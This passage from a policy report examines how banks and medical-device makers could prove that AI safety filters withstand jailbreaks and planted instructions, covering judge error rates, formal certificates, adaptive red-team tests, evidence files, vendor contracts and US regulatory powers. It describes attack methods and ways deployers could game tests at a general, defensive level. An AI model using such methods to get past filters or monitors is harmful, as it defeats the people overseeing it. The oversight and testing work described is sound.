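true rate = (measured rate − wrongful flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrongful flag rate)

In the example, this gives (1.09% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also marked, and a small error in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the bank estimates the wrongful flag rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it estimates 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number.

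*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds that uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the bank has people mark 1,000 harmless answers to measure how often the same judge wrongly flags them, then uses the judge on 10,000 test answers. To certify a failure rate below 0.1% under the paper's formula, the judge must flag fewer than about 0.54% of the test answers. But the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, so even a perfect filter would almost certainly fail. The method works for larger failure rates (the study's main illustration uses a threshold of 25%), but it can't certify that failures are rare with a judge like this one.

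A simpler remedy is to have people read every answer the judge flags, 33 in the example, though this won't find the failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 90% of all failures, a clean result supports a bound of 0.11% instead of 0.10%, and if it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

#### How good are the judges?

Judges seem to do worst on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with 6,642 human verdicts on answers that four models gave under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks often distort a model's answers, so a judge that performs well on ordinary text can fail on these. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some subjects the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

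The study probably understates how well judges would do in a complete test. To save money, people marked only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The study therefore shows that many reported successes are false, but provides little evidence of how many real ones judges miss.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) also reports misses. Two experts reviewed 270 answers and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had passed. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers.

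Chance also affects the results of a robustness test. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judges for up to ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". This reduced measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. With the judge's randomness switched off, repeating the question made no difference, so the result was repeatable but not necessarily correct.

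These errors can make one filter look better than another when it isn't. A judge may mark one version's answers more accurately than the other's, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both. A maker that retrains its filter should therefore have people mark a sample of answers from each version.

In Case A, the bank can avoid much of the problem by defining success as something a computer can check, such as whether a payment went through. To test confidentiality, it can create a fictitious customer with a distinctive balance and search the assistant's answers for that number. In Case B, clinicians will have to read many of the answers, because whether an answer about a feverish child is dangerous can depend on the child's age and weight.

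### What formal certificates guarantee

Some researchers offer certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about how a system behaves. The mathematics is sound, but each certificate holds only under certain assumptions.

#### Lumos

Lumos (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for specifying exactly which prompts a test should draw from. The user describes a network of related questions or facts, and the program builds random prompts from it, such as conversations in which each question leads naturally to the next. It then tests the model on independent samples and calculates a range for the failure rate, often with the Clopper-Pearson method. In one test, a small Qwen model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, with 95% confidence.

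Lumos ensures that the samples are independent, which an ordinary prompt collection does not. A supervisor could also read the program to see what it covers. But the guarantee applies only to prompts the program can generate. If Case A's bank wrote a program that produced only English messages, the certificate would not cover the mixed-language trick. A bank that wanted a good result could also write a program that generates easy prompts, so a supervisor would have to judge the choice of prompts as carefully as the result.

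#### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM is a defence with its own certificate. It makes several copies of each message, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This works against attacks that add a string of odd characters to a request, because such strings often fail when a few characters change.

The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this on two models and found that the attack's success rate falls gradually but doesn't reach zero. Its own certificate assumes only that the attack usually fails. In its worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of one type of attack on Llama 2. The paper calculates from measured success rates that changing six characters in the attacker's string leaves at most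 a 5% chance that the attack still works, and that ten copies of each message are typically enough to meet the target.

A regulator could do little with this certificate. It holds only if the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and its figures come from two models that are small by current standards. The organisation has to measure the success rate separately for each type of attack, so the certificate doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. The mother in Case B rewords her question without adding a fragile string of characters, and her message would mean the same with a few typing errors. Even where the guarantee holds, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Running ten copies of every message would also greatly increase the bank's computing bill.

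#### Sound bounds for a single prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate a minimum for the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A program explores possible answers word by word, concentrating on those that seem likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true chance is at least this total, because any harmful answers the program missed could only raise it. This minimum is certain, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound holds with 95% confidence.

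The method can reveal dangers that ordinary sampling would almost never find. In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put the chance of one between zero and 9.2%. With the same amount of computing, the new method raised the lower end of that range to about 4 in 100 million.

That proves the model can give a harmful answer, but a regulator needs to know that harmful answers are rare, and the upper end of the range was still 9.2%. The result also depends on what counts as harmful. In this experiment, an answer counted if it named any of three software packages, even in a general list with a warning. The method requires access to the model's internal signals and the probability of each possible next word, so a bank that rents its model probably could not use it.

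## What evidence could a hospital or bank reasonably be asked for?

American Banker's commentary on SR 26-2 predicts that examiners will still ask each bank how it tests and monitors generative AI. A bank could answer well with a nine-item file that records what the assistant must never do, how hard people tried to make it do those things, what happened, and who accepted the remaining risk. For Case A, the file might cost $335,000 in its first year, or 1.4 cents a conversation. That would be far too much for a tool that helps staff draft memos, so the evidence required has to depend on the harm a failure could cause.

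No published standard calls for the whole file. Zhou's January 2026 test framework, which draws on experience with an assistant in clinical research software, is the basis for about half of it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a preliminary draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. These practices suit tests with fixed cases better than tests against attackers who adapt.

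| Item | Who can produce it | Cost for Case A | In a published proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and forbidden outcomes | Deployer | $4,000 | Yes |
| Private test cases | Deployer | $25,000 | Yes |
| Adaptive test of the whole system | Deployer, with outside testers | $240,000 | Partly |
| Results with the filter on and off | Deployer, sometimes with the model developer | $5,000 | No, proposed here |
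| Wrongful blocks by language and group | Deployer | $5,000 | Partly |
| What happens after the filter fails | Deployer | $8,000 | Partly |
| Retest triggers | Deployer, with notices from vendors | $12,000 | Partly |
| Monitoring and incident records | Deployer | $20,000 | Yes |
| Independent review and signed statement | Outside reviewer and a senior executive | $16,000 | Partly |

The costs are illustrative and are based on $100 an hour for the bank's staff and $200 for outside specialists. Filter vendors and model developers can add their own test results, but neither knows the bank's rules, customers and payment limits, so the deployer has to do most of the work. For an authorised medical device, the maker would do most of it.

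### The nine items

#### Threat model and forbidden outcomes

The deployer lists who might attack the assistant, what access they have, and which results must never happen. Testers need this list to decide what counts as a successful attack. "Recommends a named investment to a customer" is much easier to apply than "inappropriate financial advice", which is so vague that two people could mark the same answer differently.

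The OCC's November framework contains a similar idea. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also record who can invoke a system and when a person must review or suspend it. The work might take 40 hours.

The easiest way to game this item is to leave out an inconvenient attacker. If Case A's list omits the outsider who plants text in an invoice, no later test has to cover that attacker. A reviewer can compare the list with the past year's complaints and fraud cases, and check that every tool the assistant can use has at least one forbidden outcome.

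#### Private test cases

Case A's bank might write 1,000 requests for forbidden results and 1,000 legitimate requests that resemble them. Running these would show whether the system recognises violations of the bank's own rules, which public test sets mostly don't cover. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead unless the attacks concern banking. They also warn that the rate can change from one session to the next, so the bank should run the requests several times and report the spread of results.

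Zhou calls such a collection a policy violation suite and gives each prompt an expected response, such as a refusal or a redirection. Software can then search the answers for refusal phrases and forbidden words. This search takes little effort but is easy to fool, because an answer that declines to discuss doses and then names one still contains a refusal phrase. People need to read the answers wherever a mistake could be serious. Writing, checking and marking the cases might take 250 hours.

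A deployer can game the result by adjusting the filter until it passes these test cases. Keeping the cases secret helps, but this is hard with a rented filter because every test prompt passes through the vendor's servers. The contract can forbid the vendor to train on the prompts. The bank can also hold back a quarter of the cases and use each one only once.

#### An adaptive test with its effort stated

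Testers attack the filter, model, tools and account limits together, in a copy of the service with fictitious customers. Three pairs of testers, with each tester working 200 hours, would supply 1,200 hours of labour, which accounts for most of the cost of the evidence file. The report has to state those hours, along with the testers' skills, their access and the number of messages they sent.

Zhou recommends exploring the system for weaknesses and turning each successful attack into a repeatable test, but sets no minimum level of effort. The test report could follow the FDA's advice on penetration test reports.

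Smaller banks could start with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that NIST used for its tests of hijacked assistants. It includes a simulated bank with its own tools. A bank could connect its filter to this simulation for a first test against planted instructions, but the result wouldn't cover the bank's real payment limits or account checks.

A bank that wants a favorable report can hire inexperienced testers, exclude the payments tool from testing, or commission several tests and submit only the best result. Its submission should therefore list every attack test it commissioned in the past year and record whether the testers could get past a filter known to be weak.

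#### Results with the filter on and off

If 180 of the 1,000 forbidden requests succeed without the filter and 20 succeed with it, the filter has stopped 160 of the 180, or 89%. The model had already refused the other 820 without the filter.

The bank needs both figures when it changes models. If a new model complies with 400 of the same requests and the filter still stops 89% of them, 44 will succeed instead of 20. The filter might stop a larger or smaller share of the new model's answers, but the bank can at least see from the estimate that a cheaper model could double its failures.

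Marking the second set of answers might take 50 hours. A vendor or deployer could exaggerate the filter's benefit by removing the model's safety instructions for the run without the filter, so both runs need the same settings apart from the filter. Some rented models have built-in filtering that customers can't switch off. For these, the model developer would have to run the comparison, or the file would have to include an explanation of why it is missing.

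#### Wrongful blocks by language and group

A filter can have a low average error rate and still work badly for a minority of customers. Suppose 8% of Case A's legitimate conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English. If the filter wrongly blocks 4% of the Spanish conversations and 0.2% of the English ones, the overall rate is only 0.5%, but Spanish speakers would account for nearly two thirds of the roughly 10,000 wrongful blocks each month.

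A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about 240 in Spanish. The bank should instead draw 1,000 in Spanish and 2,000 in English, which takes the same 50 hours to read. If 40 of the 1,000 Spanish conversations are wrongful blocks, the true rate for Spanish is probably between about 3% and 5%.

Banks and hospitals often lack reliable data on customers' ethnicity or disabilities. Zhou's paired prompts can help. Testers write the same question twice, change only one detail, such as the person's age or ethnicity, and compare the responses. Zhou proposes these pairs to find bias in answers, but they would work equally well for finding bias in what a filter blocks.

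Attack results need the same breakdown. Srivastava and colleagues note that most training and testing is in English, and they describe a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English test sets had missed.

Deployers can make the wrongful block rate look low by sampling easy questions, such as those about opening hours, or by not counting a conversation as blocked when the filter replaced the answer with something useless. Vendors can't measure this rate for them, because a vendor usually doesn't know which of a bank's customers had a legitimate reason to ask.

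#### What happens after the filter fails

The bank also needs to know how much damage an attacker can do once the filter misses an attack. Testers can find out by attacking the assistant with its filter switched off. Staff can then practise noticing a planted fraud and suspending the payments tool. A one-day exercise for ten people would cost about $8,000.

Suppose thieves with 200 stolen logins find a way past the filter, and the bank limits each customer's payments through the assistant to $300 a day. The bank loses up to $120,000 if it notices after two days, and up to $1.8 million if it notices after 30. In this case, detecting the attack quickly may matter more than slightly improving the filter.

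The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other industry groups, argues for judging banks on such "circuit breakers" more than on whether their paperwork is complete before launch. The argument is sound for payments, which a bank can cap and often refund, but much weaker for private data, because nobody can take back a customer's records once they are stolen.

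Shutdown exercises are easy to game if staff know the date or suspend only a test copy of the tool. A supervisor should ask when the bank last switched off the live tool.

#### Retest triggers

Zhou would rerun a fixed set of tests when the language model, prompt templates, document ranking or document collection changes. A change to the filter itself isn't on that list, although Zhou does have configuration changes set off wider tests. This longer list adds filters, tools and attacks:

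| Change or event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New filter version, threshold or template | Private cases and wrongful blocks |
| New language model | Private cases with the filter on and off, and a short adaptive test |
| New tool or higher payment limit | Threat model, adaptive test and failure exercise |
| New language or customer group | Private cases and wrongful blocks for that group |
| New source of documents | Tests with planted instructions |
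| Successful attack on this filter, at any company | The attack and variants of it |
| Twelve months since the last full test | The whole file |

Changing the language model deserves more than a quick check, because some models are easier to manipulate than others. NIST found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to planted instructions than leading US models, and were more easily tricked into sending phishing emails and giving away login details.

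A deployer could avoid a rerun by calling a change minor. To prevent this, the file should define each trigger for a rerun in advance, and an automated record of software versions should show when a trigger occurred. Twelve reruns a year, with ten hours of checking each, would cost $12,000, not counting any new adaptive test.

#### Monitoring and incident records

Zhou recommends tracking user feedback, refusal rates and the kinds of questions people ask, with alerts when a figure crosses a threshold. Case A's staff might also read 500 conversations a month in which the filter blocked a request and then passed a similar one. At two minutes each, this would take about 200 hours a year.

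A bank that reads fewer conversations will find fewer attacks, so a short incident list can reflect poor monitoring. The bank can check how many attacks its reviewers catch by planting examples in the conversations they read. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted attacks, they are catching about 75%. If they also find six real attacks, those conversations probably contain about eight. The estimate assumes real attacks are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

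Each incident record should give the date of the first successful attempt to bypass the filter, the date someone noticed it, the harm and the fix. The logged conversations contain sensitive data, so the bank has to mask what reviewers don't need and delete the rest on schedule.

#### Independent review and a signed statement

Someone who did not build or buy the assistant should check the file and repeat part of the testing. Zhou recommends separating these roles and deciding in advance which results will block a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and take a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the industry. It would also let auditors choose their own measures. Otherwise, a deployer could pick the test it expects to pass.

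The last page is a statement of remaining risk, signed by an executive who can withdraw the assistant. It has to name the failures the bank expects, the losses it will accept, and the events that would make it switch the assistant off. A sentence such as "residual risk is within appetite" would be too vague to be useful. An executive who has to sign for a specific number is more likely to ask where it came from.

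### Getting evidence from vendors

Case A's bank rents its language model and one layer of its filter. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), a bank remains responsible for activities it outsources. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes terms a bank would typically seek, including performance reports, a right to audit the vendor and its relevant subcontractors, and notice of significant changes. A bank may also test a vendor's controls directly if the risk justifies it.

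These terms cover much of what the bank needs. But the examples of changes that call for notice are events such as mergers, new subcontractors and departures of key staff, so a new version of a filter might not qualify unless the contract names it.

Banks may also be unable to get test results or performance data from large vendors, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, which reports that banks have little leverage over the few companies that supply AI models and cloud computing. Regulators have noticed a similar problem with core providers, the companies that run many banks' account systems. They say these firms sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

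The association wants regulators to stop criticising banks for lacking information that vendors won't give them. That is reasonable for a vendor's training data or internal tests, but a bank can still be asked to run its own attack test, because testers can attack the assistant from outside without knowing how the filter works.

#### Permission to attack

Vendors' terms of use often forbid customers from trying to bypass safety measures. A bank that tests its own assistant could breach its contract, and an automated system might suspend the bank's account during the test. If the live assistant uses the same account, the bank's customers would lose service too.

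The bank should get written permission to run the tests, a separate test account and the right to show the results to regulators and independent reviewers. A vendor could give the test account a stronger filter than the bank's regular account, but sending a few hundred identical prompts through both would probably reveal this.

#### Updates without notice

A reasonable contract would let the bank stay on a fixed version of the filter and require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new version and keep both available while the bank compares them. Vendors need an exception for urgent fixes, because waiting 30 days would leave the bank on a version that thieves already know how to beat. Same-day notice would be enough for these fixes.

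A bank that can't get such terms could look for changes itself by sending the same 200 prompts through the filter every day and comparing the verdicts. At AWS's list price of $0.15 per 1,000 short checks, this costs about 90 cents a month. If an update changes 1% of verdicts on prompts of this kind, the bank has an 87% chance of seeing at least one difference the next day. If it changes 5%, the chance is almost 100%. The comparison works best with a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text. It shows only that something changed, so the bank still has to rerun its private cases to learn whether the filter got worse.

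The filter vendor may rent its language model from somebody else. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that a bank should check how its direct vendors manage their subcontractors, but should not have to supervise the subcontractors itself. This can work for filters if the vendor must pass on any notice that the underlying model is changing.

#### Confidential filings

The FDA already lets suppliers submit secrets that they won't share with the device makers they supply. A supplier can put the secrets in a device master file and authorise a device maker to refer to it. The FDA's reviewer then reads the file along with the maker's application. The agency doesn't approve master files by themselves.

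A filter vendor could use a master file to show the FDA its list of successful attacks without giving Case B's maker a guide to breaking the product. But the maker also needs to know about weaknesses to guard against them, so it should at least receive a summary of the kinds of attack that work, the languages tested and the settings used. A master file would not help a hospital whose assistant does not go through FDA review.

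Banks have no close equivalent. The OCC examines some vendors' services under the Bank Service Company Act, often jointly with the other agencies, according to OCC (2025). The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that banks could report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, to help regulators decide which ones to examine. It acknowledges that examiners have limited time and that the Act may not clearly cover every AI company.

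#### Test reports that many deployers share

Few small banks could pay for 1,200 hours of attack testing. In 2025, 727 of the banks the OCC supervised had less than $1 billion in assets. If 50 banks used the same assistant in the same configuration and split the cost of a $240,000 test equally, each would pay $4,800.

Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a draft plan for an organisation that could run such a scheme. The Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization would write standards, have independent assessors check vendors against them and publish a list of certified products. Certification would be voluntary and could cover AI models. Clark Hill questions whether the organisation would have the expertise to certify new technology. An assessor who checks only a vendor's policies would add little to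 the evidence banks can already get.

A useful shared report would name the exact version and settings tested, the languages, the forbidden outcomes and how much effort the testers made. Each bank would still have to write its own threat model, measure its own wrongful blocks and test its payment limits. A bank that raised the filter's threshold or added a tool could no longer rely on the report for that part of the system. If the vendor pays for the test, it has a reason to choose a lenient assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around like this, and those terms would be just as useful here.

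Hospitals would need their own scheme, and arguably need one more than banks do, because a small rural hospital has no equivalent of a bank examiner to point out a missing test.

#### The proposed replacement for the 2023 guidance

Banks may soon have less detailed guidance to cite when they negotiate with vendors. On 11 September 2026, the bank agencies and the credit union regulator proposed guidance that would replace the 2023 text. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that the proposal omits the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Banks told the Consumer Bankers Association in May that they use this kind of detail to push back when vendors refuse a request.

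The proposal would also define a higher-risk relationship by the harm that could follow if it were disrupted. That definition fits a payment processor that goes offline better than it fits a filter, which can keep running normally while it lets attacks through.

However, the proposal allows for banks working through consortia and standard-setting bodies, which would support shared test reports. Decisions about residual risk are one of its four main components, and a signed statement would be a natural way to record them. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so banks and vendors can still ask for the guidance to include a line about model updates.

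### Three tiers

The OCC's framework ties controls to consequences and includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses by risk. Morrison Foerster's summary lists factors such as whether a decision is reversible and how sensitive the data are. The tiers below apply the same reasoning to filters, but the tiers and their costs are this report's own proposals.

| Tier | Example | What the deployer produces | Attack testing | First-year cost |
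|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal drafting aid whose output an employee checks | Short threat model, vendor's test report, 100 private cases, incident log | A few hours by staff | $4,000 |
| 2 | Public assistant that explains fees or visiting hours and cannot see personal records | All nine items in a shorter form | 80 hours | $50,000 |
| 3 | Agent that moves money, or assistant that could give a dangerous dose | The whole file | Up to 1,200 hours, depending on what an attacker could gain | Up to $335,000 |

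The most harmful action a system can take should determine the tier for the whole system. Otherwise a bank could put its chatbot in tier 2 and describe the payments tool as a separate product. An employee's review should count only if the employee actually checks the drafts, which someone approving 400 an hour isn't doing.

Permissions matter a great deal in this scheme. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST about the security of AI agents. In one filing, the consultancy BCG argued that an agent's security depends less on what its model can write than on what actions it may take. A bank can therefore move an assistant to a lower tier by removing its payments tool. NIST (2026) describes organisations doing something similar under the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system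 only the access it needs.

That reasoning doesn't hold for Case B. The system can't execute anything and has no permission to advise on doses, but it belongs in tier 3 because a parent could act on a dangerous answer if its filter failed.

### An example file for Case A

All the figures in this example are invented. The assistant is already in service, and its filter combines a word list, a trained classifier and a rented language model that acts as a judge.

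| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier | 3, because the assistant can set up payments |
| Attackers | Dishonest customer; thief with a stolen login; outsider who plants text in an invoice |
| Forbidden outcomes | Unauthorised payment; another customer's data; recommendation of a named investment; false statement about a fee or return |
| Private cases | 20 of 1,000 forbidden requests succeeded: 17 investment recommendations and 3 false statements |
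| Adaptive test | Three pairs of testers, 200 hours per pair, up to 20,000 messages, replies only. No unauthorised payment. One pair obtained another customer's balance after 140 hours. The bank then restricted look-ups to the logged-in customer, and the pair could not repeat the attack in its remaining 60 hours |
| Check on the testers | All three pairs beat last year's filter within 10 hours |
| Filter off | 180 of the same 1,000 requests succeeded |
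| Wrongful blocks | English 0.2% (4 of 2,000); Spanish 4.0% (40 of 1,000) |
| After a failure | $300 daily limit held with the filter off. Staff noticed a planted fraud after two days and suspended payments 12 minutes later. Estimated worst loss: $120,000 |
| Retesting | Triggers as listed above; 200 comparison prompts every day; 30 days' notice from the filter vendor |
| Monitoring, last quarter | 1,500 conversations read; 6 successful attacks found, none involving payments or private data; reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted examples |
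| Independent review | Outside firm with no other work for the bank or its vendors. It disagreed with the bank about the Spanish block rate, which it considers too high for continued use without extra staff |
| Remaining risk | The head of retail banking accepts a loss of up to $120,000 from one new trick, and some improper investment recommendations until the next filter update. Payments stop if the bank confirms 20 unauthorised payments in a week. Look-ups stop after one confirmed leak |

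An examiner who read this page would probably spend little time on payments, where the limit held even without the filter. The investment recommendations deserve more attention. The 17 successes show that the filter has a weakness in an area where the bank has legal duties, and the bank wrote "until the next filter update" instead of giving a date. They don't show that 1.7% of real requests for advice get through, because the bank wrote the test requests to be difficult.

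The Spanish block rate is the other obvious problem. The examiner could ask the bank to send blocked Spanish-speaking customers to a bilingual agent until the rate falls. If the bank had reported only the overall rate of 0.5%, the examiner would have had no reason to ask for this.

### What changes for Case B

Case B's main attacker is a worried parent who keeps rewording a question. The forbidden outcomes would include naming a dose above the label, missing signs of an emergency and wrongly reassuring someone who needs care. People who play parents and keep asking after a refusal could therefore do much of the adaptive testing, with professional attackers doing a smaller share. Clinicians would have to mark the answers. At $150 an hour and three minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers would cost $7,500.

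Wrongful blocks need a closer look than in Case A, because a blocked patient may be having a heart attack. Nurses should read a sample of blocked conversations and record how many contained signs of an emergency, with separate figures by language and patient age. Paired prompts could describe the same chest pain in a man and a woman, or in fluent and broken English.

No daily limit caps the harm that a wrong dose can do. If a fixed protocol supplies all dosing information, the maker can test whether an attacker can change that information. If the filter is the only safeguard, the maker has to state this plainly in the file and needs a much stronger result from adaptive testing before launch. New drug labels and changes in clinical guidelines would also trigger retests, and the maker could list all the triggers in its predetermined change control plan.

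A hospital that buys the assistant could rely on the maker's file for the version and settings tested. It would still have to test the assistant in the languages its patients speak and with any instructions the hospital has edited, and check that a nurse answers when the assistant refers someone at night.

Cost is a bigger obstacle than in Case A. At 100,000 conversations a month, a $335,000 file costs about 28 cents per conversation over a year, twenty times what the bank would pay. The signed statement is also harder to write. A bank executive can accept a loss of $120,000, but a chief medical officer would have to say how many dangerous answers are tolerable, and no test can show that there will be none.

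## Could regulators impose such a requirement, and should they?

US regulators could use existing law to require attack tests for many safety filters. The FDA could require such a test for a type of medical device, and the bank agencies could require one by regulation. None of them has proposed a binding test, and officials disagree about whether banks need more AI oversight.

### Which legal powers could carry a testing duty?

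| Means | Whom it binds | Could it require attack tests without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank regulation | Every bank the issuing agencies supervise | Yes, after public comment |
| Bank guidance | Nobody | No, it can only recommend them |
| Examination finding | One bank | Only where the bank's failure to test creates a material financial risk or breaks a law |
| Enforcement order | One bank | Yes, after an unsafe practice or a breach of law |
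| FDA special control | Every maker of that type of device | Yes |
| FDA condition of approval | The maker of one class III device | Yes |
| FDA security regulation | Makers of internet-connected devices | Yes, after public comment |
| FDA guidance | Nobody | No, it can only recommend them |

#### Banks

Under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the bank agencies set standards for bank operations, including internal controls and information systems. They could use this power to require an attack test of any assistant that can move money or access customers' records. They would first have to publish a draft and consider comments, which often takes a year or more. A February 2025 executive order also requires them to send significant rules to the White House for review.

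Part of this duty may already exist. In 2001 the agencies issued security standards for customer information that direct banks to test their key controls regularly and have independent people run or review the tests. The agencies call these standards guidelines, but they can demand a compliance plan from a bank that falls short and then issue an order. If the filter is the only thing that stops Case A's assistant from revealing a stranger's balance, an examiner could argue that it is a key control. But the standards don't specify how hard the testers must try, and they don't cover bad investment advice. A bank that restricts look-ups to the logged-in customer's accounts could reply that this restriction is the key control and the filter is only a backup.

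Guidance could describe a good attack test in detail, but a bank could ignore it. Under a rule the agencies adopted in 2021 and repeated in SR 26-2, examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

Congress can also overturn some guidance. As American Banker notes, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send their rules to Congress before the rules take effect. Congress can then overturn a rule by majority vote in both houses, if the president signs the resolution. The GAO's finding meant that the agencies should have sent SR 11-7 to Congress. It did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks, because the Act defines a rule broadly enough to include documents that bind nobody.

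The finding matters for any future guidance on attack tests because Congress can overturn guidance that counts as a rule. In 2018 it overturned guidance on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued five years earlier, after the GAO classed the guidance as a rule. An agency cannot reissue an overturned rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so if Congress overturned guidance on attack tests, the agencies would have less freedom than if they had never issued it.

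An examination finding applies to one bank and needs no public comment. But the August 2026 rule from the OCC and the FDIC directs examiners towards material financial risks. If thieves with 200 stolen logins went unnoticed for a month and took $1.8 million from Case A's bank, which has $80 billion in assets, the bank would lose about 0.002% of its assets, and an examiner would struggle to call that material. At a bank with $300 million in assets that earns 1% of its assets a year, the same theft would take more than half the annual profit. Examiners may therefore find it easiest to demand tests from small banks, which can least afford them.

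An enforcement order can go further, for example by requiring a bank to hire outside testers and fix what they find. The bank can face fines if it disobeys. However, the agency first needs evidence of an unsafe practice or a breach of law, so an order would usually come after something had gone wrong.

#### Medical devices

The FDA's special controls are better suited because they also bind later makers of the same type of device. In 2018 the agency applied them to software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, requiring clinical performance data and tests with users. For Case B, a special control could require independent testers to reword blocked questions over many turns and report how much effort they made.

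Conditions of approval could require testing to continue after launch, but they apply to class III devices, and Case B would more likely be in class II. Section 524B, the law on the security of connected devices, lets the FDA add requirements by regulation. The agency could use this power to cover many assistants at once, but it would have to treat a jailbreak as a security failure. That is easier to justify when someone plants an instruction than when a mother rewords a question about her child's medicine.

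None of these powers covers a hospital that builds its own assistant if the assistant is not a device. The federal agency that runs Medicare could fill part of this gap by issuing a regulation that adds testing to the health and safety conditions hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments. Its inspectors would then have to judge attack tests as well as nursing and infection control. For the wellness version of Case B, either Congress would have to act or the FDA would have to treat the product as a device.

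### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434 and reports that it covers agencies' websites, correspondence and new policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay the same, so the order doesn't change any regulator's power to require a filter test.

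The term "super intelligence" could matter later if it gets a legal definition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced systems, and a bank rule then required tests for "super intelligence", Case A's word list and trained classifier might fall outside the rule even though they guard the same payments tool as the language model. A rule could avoid this by describing what the software does, such as blocking forbidden requests, instead of relying on the term.

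On the day of the signing, leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI also agreed to a voluntary accord. Mills reports that it commits them to internal controls, independent outside assessments and board oversight for their most advanced models, but that it cannot be legally enforced. Even if the companies keep these commitments, nobody will have tested the filter that the bank in Case A added or the limits on its payments tool.

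In the earlier Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president said the country refuses to stifle AI innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Bank agencies can still write rules, but a testing rule would have to pass review by a White House that holds this view.

### The case for restraint

The bank agencies excluded generative AI from SR 26-2 because they consider it too new and fast-changing. A commentary in American Banker extends this argument, calling full validation before launch "nearly impossible" when vendors keep updating a system and users keep finding new uses for it. It also warns that slow validation creates risk, because criminals can use new AI tools without waiting for approval.

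The warning about delay applies strongly to filters because they are defensive tools, so a testing rule would need the same exception for urgent fixes that a vendor contract would. The argument about validation is weaker, because validators of a credit model try to understand why it works, while attack testers only need to learn whether they can make the assistant misbehave. They can do that with a system nobody fully understands, though their results will go out of date when the system changes.

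Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants requirements to depend on risk. In July 2026 she argued for a lighter approach to low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*). A week later she said banks should decide their own best uses of new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman: AI can expand credit access*). In September she said boards and managers should work actively to prevent cyber incidents, while supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'*). A strict test for an assistant that moves money and a light one for a drafting aid would be consistent with these views, but the same test for every chatbot would not.

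#### What the trade groups want

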